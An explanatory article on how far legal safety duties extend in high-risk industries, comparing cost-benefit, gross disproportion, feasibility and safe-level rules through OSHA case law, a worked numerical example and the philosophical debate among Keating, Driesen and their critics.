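# Economic feasibility limits on safety duties in high-risk industries

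## Four rules for how far a safety duty goes

Under an economic feasibility limit, an industry has a legal duty to keep making its work safer until further spending would threaten the industry's survival. American workplace law is the leading example, and parts of the federal clean air and clean water statutes work similarly. Some other laws require a safety measure only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. British workplace law goes further and requires the measure unless its cost is far out of proportion to the risk. Some food and air pollution laws set a safe level regardless of cost. Lawmakers writing safety duties for newer hazards, including artificial intelligence, have to choose from much the same rules.

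The duty needs a stopping point because risk almost never reaches zero. A company can usually add one more guard, sensor or inspection, but once it has taken the cheap and effective measures, the rest tend to cost more and prevent less. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells new staff in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that only stopping an activity removes all of its risk, and that some people will come to harm even where a company has done everything the law requires. In the guide's two easy cases, £1m is plainly too much to spend to spare five employees bruised knees, but plainly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real decisions fall between these, and the rules differ in how they settle them.

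### The rules and their terms

The word "precaution" covers any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, including delay, reduced output or closure. Under the cost-benefit rule, a company must take precautions until the next one costs more than the harm it prevents is worth. The legal scholar Keating (2018) explains the reasoning in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, though he rejects the view that no other rule makes sense. Society is best off when the combined cost of preventing accidents and suffering them is lowest, and spending either more or less on safety than this raises the total.

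The gross disproportion rule requires every precaution unless its cost is far out of proportion to the risk it removes, and the company has to show that it is. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. This is the traditional British reading of "reasonably practicable" in "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE has no formula for "gross", but its nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb that HSE put to a public inquiry in 1987. Under that rule, costs of up to three times the benefits are not grossly disproportionate where the risk falls on workers.

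The feasibility rule requires an industry to reduce a significant risk as far as it can without threatening its own existence or competitive structure, regardless of how the cost compares with the lives saved. In its 1981 judgment on cotton dust, the US Supreme Court ruled out that comparison because it read "feasible" in the workplace safety statute as "capable of being done".

A significant risk is one large enough for the law to require its reduction. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, must find such a risk before it can issue a health standard. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated the guide for judging significance when it upheld a limit on silica dust in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). A one-in-a-thousand chance that exposure will kill a worker can reasonably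 count as significant, and a one-in-a-billion chance probably does not. OSHA does not have to calculate the exact probability.

Feasibility has two parts. The first, technological feasibility, is whether methods of meeting the requirement exist or can be developed in time. OSHA has to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the limit in most of its operations. The D.C. Circuit explained that the agency may even set a limit no plant has ever met, if it allows enough time and has substantial evidence that companies working in good faith could develop the means. OSHA allowed five years for silica dust in hydraulic fracturing, where controls were still immature.

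A safety standard is economically feasible only if the industry as a whole can bear the cost and survive. A standard can meet this condition and still bankrupt some of the weaker companies. The law also protects the industry's competitive structure, so a standard that left a few large firms in place of many competitors could fail even if production continued.

Under the safe-level rule, an industry must reduce risk to a set safe level whatever the cost, and must stop the activity if it cannot reach that level. Keating's example is the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which allows pesticide residue on food only where there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to it. Regulators must add a further safety margin for infants and children. Keating takes "safe" to mean that no significant risk remains, not that the risk is zero.

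Keating ranks three of these rules by strictness. The safe-level rule normally allows the least risk, the feasibility rule allows more, and the cost-benefit rule allows the most. OSHA's 2006 limit on hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen used in electroplating and other trades, is consistent with this ranking. Waisman (2016), in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, reports that OSHA set the limit at 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, the lowest level it considered feasible. On one plausible set of assumptions, a cost-benefit rule would have set it at 10 micrograms. However, the ranking can reverse depending on the industry's finances.

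### The value of a statistical life

A regulator who wants to compare the cost of a precaution with the deaths it prevents needs both in the same unit. Analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the arithmetic in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose a policy would lower the risk of death over the next year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, preventing one death on average. If each person would pay $100 for that reduction, the value of a statistical life is $10m. This is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and EPA has considered dropping the name because it suggests that meaning.

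Economists infer the figure from surveys and from choices people make between money and danger, such as the extra pay that risky jobs command or the price buyers accept for smoke detectors and car safety features. The results vary, and so do the official figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025, against $9.1m for 2012. The increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes. On its website, EPA still recommends $7.4m in 2006 dollars, which analysts must update themselves.

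Two American agencies changed how they value lives in early 2026. The Consumer Product Safety Commission announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it had withdrawn 2024 guidance that told analysts to test their results with a child's life valued at $26m, twice an adult's. The commission considered the evidence for doubling too thin and returned to one figure for all ages. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered its earlier estimates too uncertain. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that the agency would still consider lives saved, ABC News (2026) reported. But without a dollar value for those lives, the cost-benefit rule has no definite stopping point, because the analyst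 has no common unit for comparing costs with deaths prevented.

The feasibility and safe-level rules do not require such a price. Some statutes prohibit the comparison, and EPA cites the air quality standards provisions of the Clean Air Act as an example.

### A worked example

An invented industry has 10,000 workers, 25 deaths a year and an annual profit of $150m. A worker there has a 1-in-400 chance of dying on the job each year, whereas HSE puts the yearly risk of a fatal workplace accident in Great Britain below 1 in 100,000. Engineers have found five technologically feasible controls, which the industry would install in order.

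Regulators value a life at $10m and treat a cost as grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. They set the safe level at one death per 10,000 workers a year. The industry cannot raise prices to cover the cost of the controls, and it closes if that cost exceeds its profit for the year.

| Control | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented | Total cost so far | Deaths remaining | Rules that require it |
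|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 16 | $0.6m | $10m | 9 | All four |
| 2 | $20m | 4 | $5m | $30m | 5 | All four |
| 3 | $40m | 2 | $20m | $70m | 3 | Gross disproportion, feasibility, safe-level |
| 4 | $40m | 1 | $40m | $110m | 2 | Feasibility, safe-level |
| 5 | $100m | 1 | $100m | $210m | 1 | Safe-level |

The cost-benefit rule stops after control 2, with five deaths a year remaining. Control 2 costs $5m for each death it prevents, half the $10m regulators assign to a life, while control 3 costs $20m. The rule has to assess one control at a time because the surplus of benefits over costs falls from $170m after control 2 to $30m after control 5. A crude test of total benefits against total costs would approve all five controls, which together cost $210m and provide $240m in benefits by preventing 24 deaths.

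Under the gross disproportion rule, the industry must also install control 3, because it costs twice the benefit. Control 4 costs four times the benefit, so the duty ends after control 3, with three deaths remaining. This result depends on the value placed on a life. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2m, the threshold for "gross" rises from $30m to $42.6m per death, and control 4 becomes compulsory. The cost-benefit rule still requires only controls 1 and 2.

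The feasibility rule depends on the total cost so far. The first four controls cost $110m and leave the industry $40m of profit. The fifth would raise the total to $210m, more than the industry can pay, so the duty ends after control 4, with two deaths a year remaining. The safe-level rule requires control 5 because nothing less brings deaths down to one a year. The industry cannot pay for it and closes. Its workers no longer face this danger, but whatever replaces the industry may bring its own risks.

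OSHA's actual test is more complex than comparing cost with total profit. According to the D.C. Circuit, the agency generally considers a standard feasible if it costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue or 10% of its profit, and looks more closely above those thresholds. It can also find a standard infeasible when the cost is well below total profit. Waisman describes a stricter chromium limit that would have cost electroplaters 65% of their profits. OSHA thought the industry would probably survive but that its competitive structure could change. By that reasoning, control 4 might already be infeasible, since it brings the total cost to 73% of profit.

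Now change only the profit.

| Rule | Profit of $150m | Profit of $300m | Profit of $25m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Controls 1–2, 5 deaths remain | Controls 1–2, 5 deaths remain | Controls 1–2, industry closes |
| Gross disproportion | Controls 1–3, 3 deaths remain | Controls 1–3, 3 deaths remain | Controls 1–3, industry closes |
| Feasibility | Controls 1–4, 2 deaths remain | Controls 1–5, 1 death remains | Control 1 only, 9 deaths remain |
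| Safe-level | Controls 1–5, industry closes | Controls 1–5, 1 death remains | Controls 1–5, industry closes |

At $300m, the feasibility rule requires control 5, which costs $100m to save a single life, because the industry can now afford it. This is so even though the work is no more dangerous than before and the control is no more effective. The duty might not end there, because one death per 10,000 workers a year adds up to about 4.5 per 1,000 over the 45-year working life that OSHA assumed for silica. That is above the one-in-a-thousand guide for a significant risk. If engineers found a sixth control that the industry could afford, the feasibility rule would require it, but the safe-level rule would not, given the level set in this example.

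At $25m, the feasibility rule requires only control 1. Control 2 would save four lives a year at $5m each, well below the value regulators themselves place on a life, but it would raise the total cost to $30m and close the industry. The other three rules require the same controls as before, and each would shut down this poorer industry. The feasibility rule is now the most lenient of the four, though it is normally stricter than the cost-benefit rule.

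Whether that leniency is a mistake depends partly on what customers, employees and suppliers would lose if the industry closed, which the table leaves out. After control 1, the industry earns $15m a year but has nine worker deaths a year, which regulators would value at $90m. A full cost-benefit analysis would treat closure as one more precaution and include the losses it would cause. If those losses came to less than $75m a year, closure would be the better outcome under the cost-benefit rule itself. If they were much larger, the same analysis could favour keeping the industry open with control 1 alone.

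## The feasibility rule in American workplace law

The American feasibility rule comes from one sentence in section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. When OSHA sets a standard for "toxic materials or harmful physical agents", which include dusts and industrial chemicals, it must choose the one that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers "material impairment of health or functional capacity". This includes employees who work with the hazard regularly for their entire career.

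This sentence does not cover ordinary safety standards, such as those for ladders or machine guards. Those standards only have to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and the U.S. Supreme Court left open in 1981 whether that phrase requires OSHA to weigh costs against benefits.

Congress put feasibility into the Act because some senators feared it would otherwise demand perfect safety, which is impossible. A House committee had approved a version under which no worker could suffer any impairment of health, whether or not industry could achieve this. Senator Jacob Javits added feasibility in the Senate. Senator Peter Dominick still worried that a literal reading could "close every business in this nation", since every job carries some risk. He tried and failed to delete the sentence, then helped write the final version, which covers only toxic materials and harmful agents and only "material"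 impairment.

### Significant risk and the benzene case

OSHA once presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, and its cancer policy automatically called for the lowest feasible limit. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, which concerned benzene. The decision requires OSHA to show first that long-term exposure at current levels more likely than not presents a significant risk, and that a change in working practices could reduce it. Only a plurality of the justices joined that opinion, but the D.C. Circuit notes that a majority endorsed the requirement a year later. The plurality reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk.

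The Fifth Circuit's *Texas Independent Ginners Association v. Marshall* (1980) is an early example of OSHA losing at this stage. Cotton gins separate the fibre from the seed, and OSHA had ordered them to protect workers from lung disease by providing medical tests, respirators and training. But the average gin worker did the job for about seven weeks a year and spent half that time outdoors. The one American study of gin workers found chronic respiratory disease in 30% of them and 39% of a comparison group. The court held that OSHA had not shown that there was a significant risk or that its rules were reasonably necessary.

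OSHA had narrowed those rules on feasibility grounds before they reached the court. It set no dust limit for cotton gins, partly because it did not know the right level for seasonal work and partly because of cost. Emission controls would have raised the cost of building an average gin by 65% and farmers' ginning costs by 50%.

### The cotton dust case

Cotton dust in textile mills causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", which begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can end in permanent disability. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about 1 in 12, had the most disabling form. In 1978, OSHA limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn making, 750 in weaving and 500 in most other processes. Mills had four years to comply, mainly through ventilation and better cleaning, and had to supply respirators in the meantime.

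OSHA set the yarn limit at 200 micrograms, a level at which it expected about 13% of workers to have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis. The industry had proposed 500 micrograms, at which the figure would have been about 25%. A union asked for 100, but OSHA concluded that the industry did not have the technology to reach it.

The industry sued, arguing that OSHA must also show a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and its benefits. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the dictionary meaning of "feasible" and also held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits. Congress had placed workers' health above every consideration except those that make protection unachievable, so OSHA could not strike a different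 balance.

Brennan pointed out that when Congress wants cost-benefit analysis, it says so explicitly. A 1978 law on offshore drilling, for example, calls for the safest technologies that are "economically feasible", then exempts those whose extra benefits clearly do not justify their extra cost. The exemption would have been unnecessary if "feasible" already implied weighing costs against benefits.

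The industry also relied on the Act's general requirement that standards be "reasonably necessary or appropriate". Brennan answered that reading a cost-benefit test into this requirement would leave the words "to the extent feasible" with no effect. If a cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and a feasibility analysis supported 500, for example, OSHA would have to choose 1,000. He accepted that the general requirement might still rule out waste. If one respirator protected a worker as well as five, OSHA might not be able to insist on five merely because employers could afford them.

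The industry also argued that money spent controlling cotton dust might protect more workers elsewhere. The majority thought this argument belonged under other parts of the Act, which may let OSHA compare costs and benefits when it decides which hazards to regulate. The argument did not affect how strict a health standard had to be once OSHA issued one.

### The $656.5m estimate

OSHA still had to show that the mills could afford the standard, years before anyone knew what they would spend. It estimated the total cost at $656.5m, made up of $543m for engineering controls in textile mills, $75m for cottonseed processing, $31.5m for waste processing and $7m for monitoring, medical checks and similar duties.

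The largest item, $543m, was also the weakest. Two executives from companies that made dust control equipment had produced the figure on the industry's behalf, using a survey of 353 mills. It was too low in one respect, because for some operations they had estimated the cost of meeting looser limits than the ones OSHA adopted. OSHA thought it was too high in others. For instance, it might have included machines that handled only synthetic fibre, and it made no allowance for old equipment that mills would have replaced anyway. OSHA treated these errors as roughly cancelling out.

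Justice Potter Stewart dissented only over OSHA's cost estimate. He wrote that OSHA had never relied on a study that predicted the cost of the standard it actually issued, so it could not have known whether the standard was affordable. The criticism is fair, and the Supreme Court majority agreed that an estimate for the actual standard would have been preferable. The majority still upheld OSHA's figure because the industry had kept detailed data confidential and the Act requires only the best available evidence.

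But the feasibility finding had a large margin for error. OSHA's contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, had studied an earlier, stricter proposal of 200 micrograms for every process. The institute estimated that this proposal would cost $2.7bn, more than four times OSHA's estimate for the final standard, and still concluded that the industry as a whole would not be seriously threatened. Yarn makers could keep their previous rate of return by raising prices by 0.22 to 6.25 cents per dollar of sales, depending on the operation. If they could not raise prices at all, one of the six types of yarn operation would lose money. The other five would earn between 1.4% and 3.9% on investment, compared with an industry average of 4.1% before the standard. The institute expected higher prices to reduce consumption of cotton yarn by only 1.68%.

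OSHA had found that the industry would stay profitable and competitive in the long run, so the justices did not need to decide whether a standard that threatened an industry's long-term profitability could still count as "feasible", and they expressly left that question open. The rule that a standard must not threaten an industry's survival therefore comes mainly from the appeals courts.

### Why the industry counts and the firm does not

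The D.C. Circuit began to define the limit of economic feasibility in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), where it observed that Congress did not seem to want to protect employees by "putting their employers out of business". It developed the test in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), a case about lead. Under the court's 2017 restatement, a standard is economically feasible unless it would "threaten massive dislocation to, or imperil the existence of, the industry", even if it will "portend disaster for some marginal firms". OSHA must support a finding of feasibility with a reasonable cost estimate.

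The Act's history helps to explain why the failure of individual companies does not make a standard infeasible. In 1970 a Senate committee complained that careless employers were undercutting those who spent money on safety, and that many companies, especially smaller ones, could not make the investment and stay competitive unless the law required their rivals to do the same. If each company's duty were limited to what it could afford, a company could win an exemption by neglecting its equipment for years, leaving the workers who most needed protection with the least.

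Congress expected compliance to cause hardship. The Act lets employers ask for more time if they cannot get the necessary staff, materials or equipment, but the House and Senate negotiators who settled the final bill refused to accept economic hardship as a reason. The Act instead made small businesses eligible for government loans to help them comply.

This justification works best for companies that fell behind because they avoided spending on safety. But a company can also be marginal because it is small, new or in a declining region. The courts' test makes an exception for such companies only if so many would fail that the industry's competitive structure would change.

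An employer that cannot defeat an OSHA standard by showing that it cannot afford to comply may still be able to contest a particular order on that ground. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations. Its *Smith Steel Casting Company* describes a case in which one of its judges ordered the company to install engineering controls. The Fifth Circuit set the order aside in 1986 because the evidence did not establish that the controls were economically feasible, and it sent the case back for more evidence. Under OSHA's current silica rule, a company whose engineering controls cannot bring exposure down to the limit must still use them as far as feasible and also give its workers respirators.

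### How OSHA tests affordability: the silica rule

Breathing dust from silica, a mineral in sand, rock and concrete, can cause lung cancer and silicosis, an irreversible lung disease. More than two million American workers are exposed to it. In 2016, OSHA cut the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction, and expected this to prevent 642 deaths and 918 cases of disease a year. OSHA estimated that exposure at the old limit of 100 over a working life would cause 85 deaths per 1,000 workers from lung diseases other than cancer, and that exposure at the new limit would still cause 44. That is 44 times the benzene guide of one in a thousand, and OSHA called the remaining risk significant.

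To test whether industries can afford a rule, OSHA first divides the economy into categories. For the silica rule, it assessed subgroups of foundries and construction separately, but assessed hydraulic fracturing as part of a wider category of support services for oil and gas. A broad category can hide a struggling trade among healthier ones.

OSHA then estimates what the standard will cost a typical employer each year. It prices the cheapest combination of controls that would reach the limit, and counts only the cost that the new standard adds. The law already required foundries to keep silica below 100 micrograms. For foundries that had not met that requirement, OSHA attributed half the cost of reaching the new limit of 50 to the old rule and half to the new one.

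OSHA then compares the yearly cost with its thresholds of 1% of revenue and 10% of profit, which come from its own practice and not from the Act. In the explanation it published with the silica limit, OSHA wrote that there was "no hard and fast rule" and described the thresholds as fairly modest.

Costs were below the thresholds in all three industries that challenged the silica rule on economic grounds. They were at most 5.62% of profit in any foundry subgroup and 3.66% in any construction subgroup. Doubling OSHA's estimate for foundries, or tripling it for construction, would only just have triggered a closer look. Hydraulic fracturing was closer to the thresholds, with costs at 7.94% of profit and 0.56% of revenue.

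The industry groups argued that these figures were unrealistic. They said the revenues and profits OSHA used for hydraulic fracturing did not reflect the collapse in oil prices. OSHA admitted that the collapse had caused bankruptcies, but it cited a forecast that prices would recover. It also calculated that the rule would cost the industry only a small fraction of what swings in energy prices did. The D.C. Circuit accepted OSHA's reasoning, remarking that the industry had raised doubts about its own financial health but had not claimed that the rule would destroy it.

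That answer is only partly satisfying, because a small extra cost can still close a company that is already failing, and the feasibility rule is supposed to be less strict when an industry is weak. OSHA based its finding partly on an oil price forecast, though it also gave companies five years to comply, which offered some protection if the forecast was wrong.

The industry's other main objection was that costs exceeded OSHA's thresholds for small and very small employers in hydraulic fracturing and for very small foundries. The judges replied that the law allows rules that cause some companies to fail, and that exceeding a threshold only requires OSHA to investigate further, which it had done. OSHA had concluded from that investigation that there would be no massive dislocation.

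Foundries also submitted a consultant's study with much higher cost estimates. The consultant had priced controls for each facility, while OSHA had priced them for each exposed worker. The court recognised that OSHA's method might understate the cost where a company needed expensive equipment to protect a few people, and that the consultant's method ignored cheaper solutions where only some workers were exposed. It declined to choose between them, since OSHA only had to support its own method with substantial evidence. This deference gives OSHA considerable freedom to decide what an industry can afford, provided it explains its figures.

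### Cases OSHA has lost on feasibility

OSHA loses in court when it has not studied an industry closely enough. The appeals court that approved the cotton dust standard for textile mills sent the part covering cottonseed oil producers back to OSHA, because the agency had not adequately shown that those producers could afford to comply.

Makers of dry colour mixtures won a similar ruling on cadmium, a toxic metal used in pigments. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Color Pigments Mfrs. Ass'n v. OSHA*, the court doubted that these companies could recover the cost of new equipment by raising prices. The market for cadmium-based colours had shrunk by 35%, leaving fewer sales to cover that cost. The court told OSHA to examine whether this particular industry could meet the limit, technologically and economically. The cotton mills had been in a stronger position because the Research Triangle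 Institute expected them to raise prices and lose very few sales.

OSHA suffered its largest defeat when it tried to regulate faster. Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992) notes that OSHA had issued only 24 standards for specific substances by 1989. That year it set limits for 428 substances in a single rule. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, challenged the rule before the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court. According to a summary by the legal study site LSD.Law, OSHA had judged feasibility for very broad sectors of the economy and had not made separate findings for each substance. In 1992, the court vacated the whole rule for lack of substantial evidence. Feasibility findings are therefore easy to defend when OSHA does the detailed work, but that work makes it difficult to regulate many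 hazards quickly.

### The rule in late 2026

Section 6(b)(5) remains the governing test for health standards, and recent court challenges have mostly concerned other parts of the Act. Allstates Refractory Contractors, an Ohio company that services industrial furnaces, argued that the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate" is too vague to guide OSHA, and that Congress had therefore unconstitutionally handed over its power to make law. The Sixth Circuit rejected the argument (Justia, *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su*, 2023), observing that courts had "uniformly rejected" such challenges for half a century (*Allstates Cert Petition Appendix*, 2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in July 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024).

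Two Texas produce associations renewed the challenge in December 2025, with a theory that Morgan Lewis' *In OSH Act Constitutionality Challenge, Texas Produce Groups Try Their Luck* (2025) describes as nearly identical. The *Complaint Tex Intl Produce Assoc. v. OSHA* (2025) draws on Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Allstates. Section 6(b)(5) gives OSHA more specific instructions than the phrase the associations are challenging, so it might survive even if they won. But the challenged phrase also applies to health standards, and Justice William Rehnquist's dissent in the cotton dust case raised the same constitutional objection to the words "to the extent feasible" in Section 6(b)(5).

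Courts have also become less willing to accept OSHA's reading of the Act. In July 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down a requirement that employers record work-related mental illnesses. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* explains that the judges interpreted the statute themselves, as the Supreme Court now requires, rather than asking only whether OSHA's interpretation was permissible. National Law Review's *5th Circuit May Have Opened Door to New Challenges* suggests that employers could use the same reasoning to challenge OSHA's deadlines for reporting accidents.

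Neither article is about feasibility. The ban on cost-benefit analysis for health standards looks fairly secure because the Supreme Court based it on its own reading of the statute in 1981. The threshold at which harm to an industry makes a standard infeasible is more open to challenge because the Court did not decide it.

The Trump administration is trying to relax existing standards. *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Faces Pushback from Its Own Committee* (Sabitoni, 2026) lists proposed changes to chemical exposure requirements, lighting rules and the Act's general duty clause. OSHA also wants to remove detailed respirator requirements from its standards for asbestos, lead and other substances, and to end medical checks for workers who wear certain respirators. None of the respirator proposals was final on 30 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Seeks to Weaken Respirator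 Protections for Workers*. OSHA's construction advisory committee had voted five to four against ending the medical checks and advised the agency to keep the high-efficiency filter requirements for asbestos and lead.

In these proposals, OSHA argues that the medical checks have no proven benefit, and that newer filters make the special requirements for asbestos and lead unnecessary. Affordability is not the issue. OSHA expects employers to save about $81m a year if the checks end, or roughly $620 for each of the 131,000 firms affected.

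Unions can sue if they think OSHA has required too little. In the silica case, the D.C. Circuit first asked them for evidence that the extra protection they wanted was feasible and would bring more than a trivial benefit. The unions won on one point, with the court finding that OSHA had not adequately explained why it left out job protections for workers whose doctors advise them to avoid silica, and ordering it to reconsider.

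## The moral case for stopping at the industry's survival

Congress chose the feasibility rule for workplace health hazards, but that does not make it a good rule. It can require very costly precautions in a rich industry while excusing a poor industry from much cheaper ones. The rule's defenders have a much better case for requiring precautions whose costs exceed their benefits than for ending the duty where the industry's survival is in doubt.

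### Spread costs and concentrated harms

*Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), by the legal scholar David Driesen, asks whether an industry should have to spend $10m to save one worker from dying painfully of cancer. Driesen thinks the answer depends on who bears the cost. If the industry sells a million televisions a year and raises the price of each by $10, no buyer loses much and the worker lives. If the same $10m closes much of the industry and puts 10,000 people out of work, the choice is far harder. Driesen thinks a reasonable person could still put the worker's life first, or could decide that regulators should not routinely impose permanent unemployment on so many people.

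When Driesen wrote, $10m was more than American agencies usually put on a life, so a cost-benefit rule would have rejected the precaution even in the television case. It would pass at the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2m. But the argument works just as well for a $20m precaution, which would fail the test while adding $20 to the price of each television, still a small loss to each buyer.

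Driesen calls his reasoning the concentration principle. Costs spread over many people almost always have minor effects on each, while costs that fall on a few can ruin their lives. Driesen (2005) points out in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* that pollution concentrates severe harm on victims it strikes more or less at random. Companies usually pass the cost of controlling it on to consumers through small price rises. He supports the feasibility rule because widespread plant closures would concentrate the cost on a particular group of workers. Dov Waisman, who described OSHA's choice of a chromium limit, also defends the rule on grounds of equity, which concerns how burdens are distributed as well as their total size.

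Driesen draws on research into happiness to explain why small price rises matter so little. He argues that beyond a basic minimum, buying more does little for people's well-being, whereas their health, families and colleagues matter a great deal. Prices also constantly rise and fall for other reasons, and the increases that agencies predict often fail to appear because producers find cheaper methods. He accepts that even a small increase in the price of a life-saving medicine could kill someone who could not afford it, but he answers that programmes such as food stamps and health insurance exist to prevent such harm, and that governments should fix any gaps in them.

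This argument is less convincing when many regulations raise prices at once. A household may not notice an extra $10 on a television but may well notice hundreds of similar increases. Driesen allows that legislators could usefully study the cumulative cost of whole programmes, but he would let agencies ignore widely spread costs when they write individual rules, which is reasonable only if somebody keeps track of the total.

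### Why small losses may not add up to a death

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of what people owe one another. Keating borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Transmitting equipment has fallen on a technician during a live sports broadcast, with tens of millions watching. He is in agony and could die, and the only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast for thirty minutes. If an analyst added up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. Keating finds this unacceptable because no viewer stands to lose anything comparable to what the technician would lose.

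The example illustrates what philosophers call the separateness of persons. A car buyer who decides that an optional safety device is not worth the money takes a risk for her own benefit, whereas the technician would suffer so that other people could watch a match. In Keating's view, cost-benefit analysis wrongly treats these gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. He thinks supporters of a rule about risk must be able to justify it both to the people in danger and to the people who benefit.

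Keating gives physical injury special weight because it takes away abilities people need whatever they want from life, while the value of a benefit depends much more on a person's own aims. In *Between absolutism and efficiency* (2019), he observes that a rescuer may break someone's arm without consent to save them from drowning, but that nobody may break it to inject a serum that would make them as clever as the philosopher David Hume.

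Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, accepts the cost-benefit rule where money can repair the damage. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged it. Saving the ship was efficient, and the shipowner could make the outcome fair by paying for the dock afterwards. Money cannot repair a worker's death, so Keating argues that when an activity threatens devastating injury, the people running it must treat those at risk fairly beforehand, through the precautions they take. Only a burden of comparable importance can justify leaving a significant risk in place. Lower profits and higher prices do not qualify, so precaution must continue past the cost-benefit point, but it may stop where going further would cripple the activity.

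The technician is a known person who is already badly hurt, whereas a regulator setting an exposure limit usually faces a large group of people who each have a small chance of dying. Suppose the television industry in Driesen's example employs 10,000 people, one of whom is expected to die. Each worker then faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, and if regulators value a life at $10m, avoiding that risk is worth about $1,000 to each worker. This is a hundred times what each buyer would pay, so the workers still have the stronger claim, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the technician and a viewer.

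Keating's argument is much stronger for silica, where the lifetime risk of death is more than 4% even at OSHA's new limit. A risk of that size is a grave burden on every worker, including those who never fall ill. Keating applies his argument only to significant risks. He thinks people have to accept smaller ones because a society that eliminated them could not farm, build or drive.

### The exchange in *Revus*

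The legal scholars Dan Priel, Mark Grady and Mark Geistfeld responded to Keating in the journal *Revus* in 2019. Keating replied in the same journal, setting out their objections and defending the safe-level and feasibility rules as a middle way between pricing every risk and forbidding all of them.

According to Keating, Priel thinks a psychological bias explains the appeal of these rules. People react more strongly to a known victim than to an anonymous one, and to an unusual danger than to a familiar one. Neither difference seems to justify spending more. Priel asks whether society should put $500,000 into preventing car accidents or heart attacks. Keating replies that hardly anyone ever faces that choice, and that particular people owe safety duties to those they endanger. A company whose latex gloves give health workers a severe allergy cannot meet its duty by donating to a cancer charity,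 even if the donation would save more lives.

Keating had earlier mocked the idea that governments should simply pursue the largest gain in life expectancy. He cited a statistician who suggested that a rational government would set up computer dating services, since unmarried men lose an average of 3,500 days of life, while male smokers lose only 2,250.

Keating is right that an employer cannot excuse a danger to its own workers by pointing to better uses for the money. But the argument applies less strongly to a legislature, which has to decide what duties employers should have and can reasonably ask whether different duties would save more lives.

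Grady argues that courts already use cost-benefit analysis. In one of his examples, a 1940 New Hampshire case, a power line snapped in a storm and touched a telephone wire, causing a loud noise on a woman's telephone that injured her. She said the power company should have insulated its line or hung a mesh basket beneath it. The court disagreed, because either precaution would have made a fallen line more likely to electrocute a pedestrian. Keating answers that the judges compared one physical danger with another and did not weigh either against money. This seems a fair reading, and it means that someone who opposes cost-benefit analysis can still reject a precaution that would cause more injuries than it prevents.

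Geistfeld's objection is harder to answer. He thinks the methods of cost-benefit analysis can be used to protect people's rights as well as to increase total welfare. If people have a right to be free of a risk, the analyst should ask how much money they would need to receive before accepting it, which can be far more than they would pay to avoid it. Keating objects that someone with such a right could refuse every offer. He also thinks prices measure people's preferences, when the question is whose need is more urgent. But he offers no method for comparing needs when both are urgent, which hardly matters for the technician and the viewers but is a serious problem when a regulator must choose between workers' lives and workers' jobs.

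### Does an industry's survival matter enough?

Keating's argument works only if closing an industry is as serious as the deaths that stricter precautions would prevent. He justifies the survival limit for activities that "we cannot live without", such as cotton milling and oil refining. He says closing them would harm the workers more than the remaining risk does. Earlier, he calls the feasibility rule "a more difficult case" than the safe-level rule and writes that it depends on how valuable the activity is.

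The point about workers is strong because the same people face the danger and need the jobs. In the television example, each of the 10,000 workers would lose a job for certain to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Most would surely rather keep the job. The separateness of persons is no objection here, since the trade-off falls within each worker's own life.

But this reasoning does not cover every case under the feasibility rule. The risk from silica was far higher, and many people might give up a job to escape it. With pollution, the people who fall ill are often neighbours who do not work at the plant. Driesen suggests that when many industries add to the same pollution, regulators can regulate one that cannot afford controls less strictly and compensate by being stricter with the others. This may help the neighbours, but workers who breathe dust inside a mill gain nothing from tighter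 controls elsewhere.

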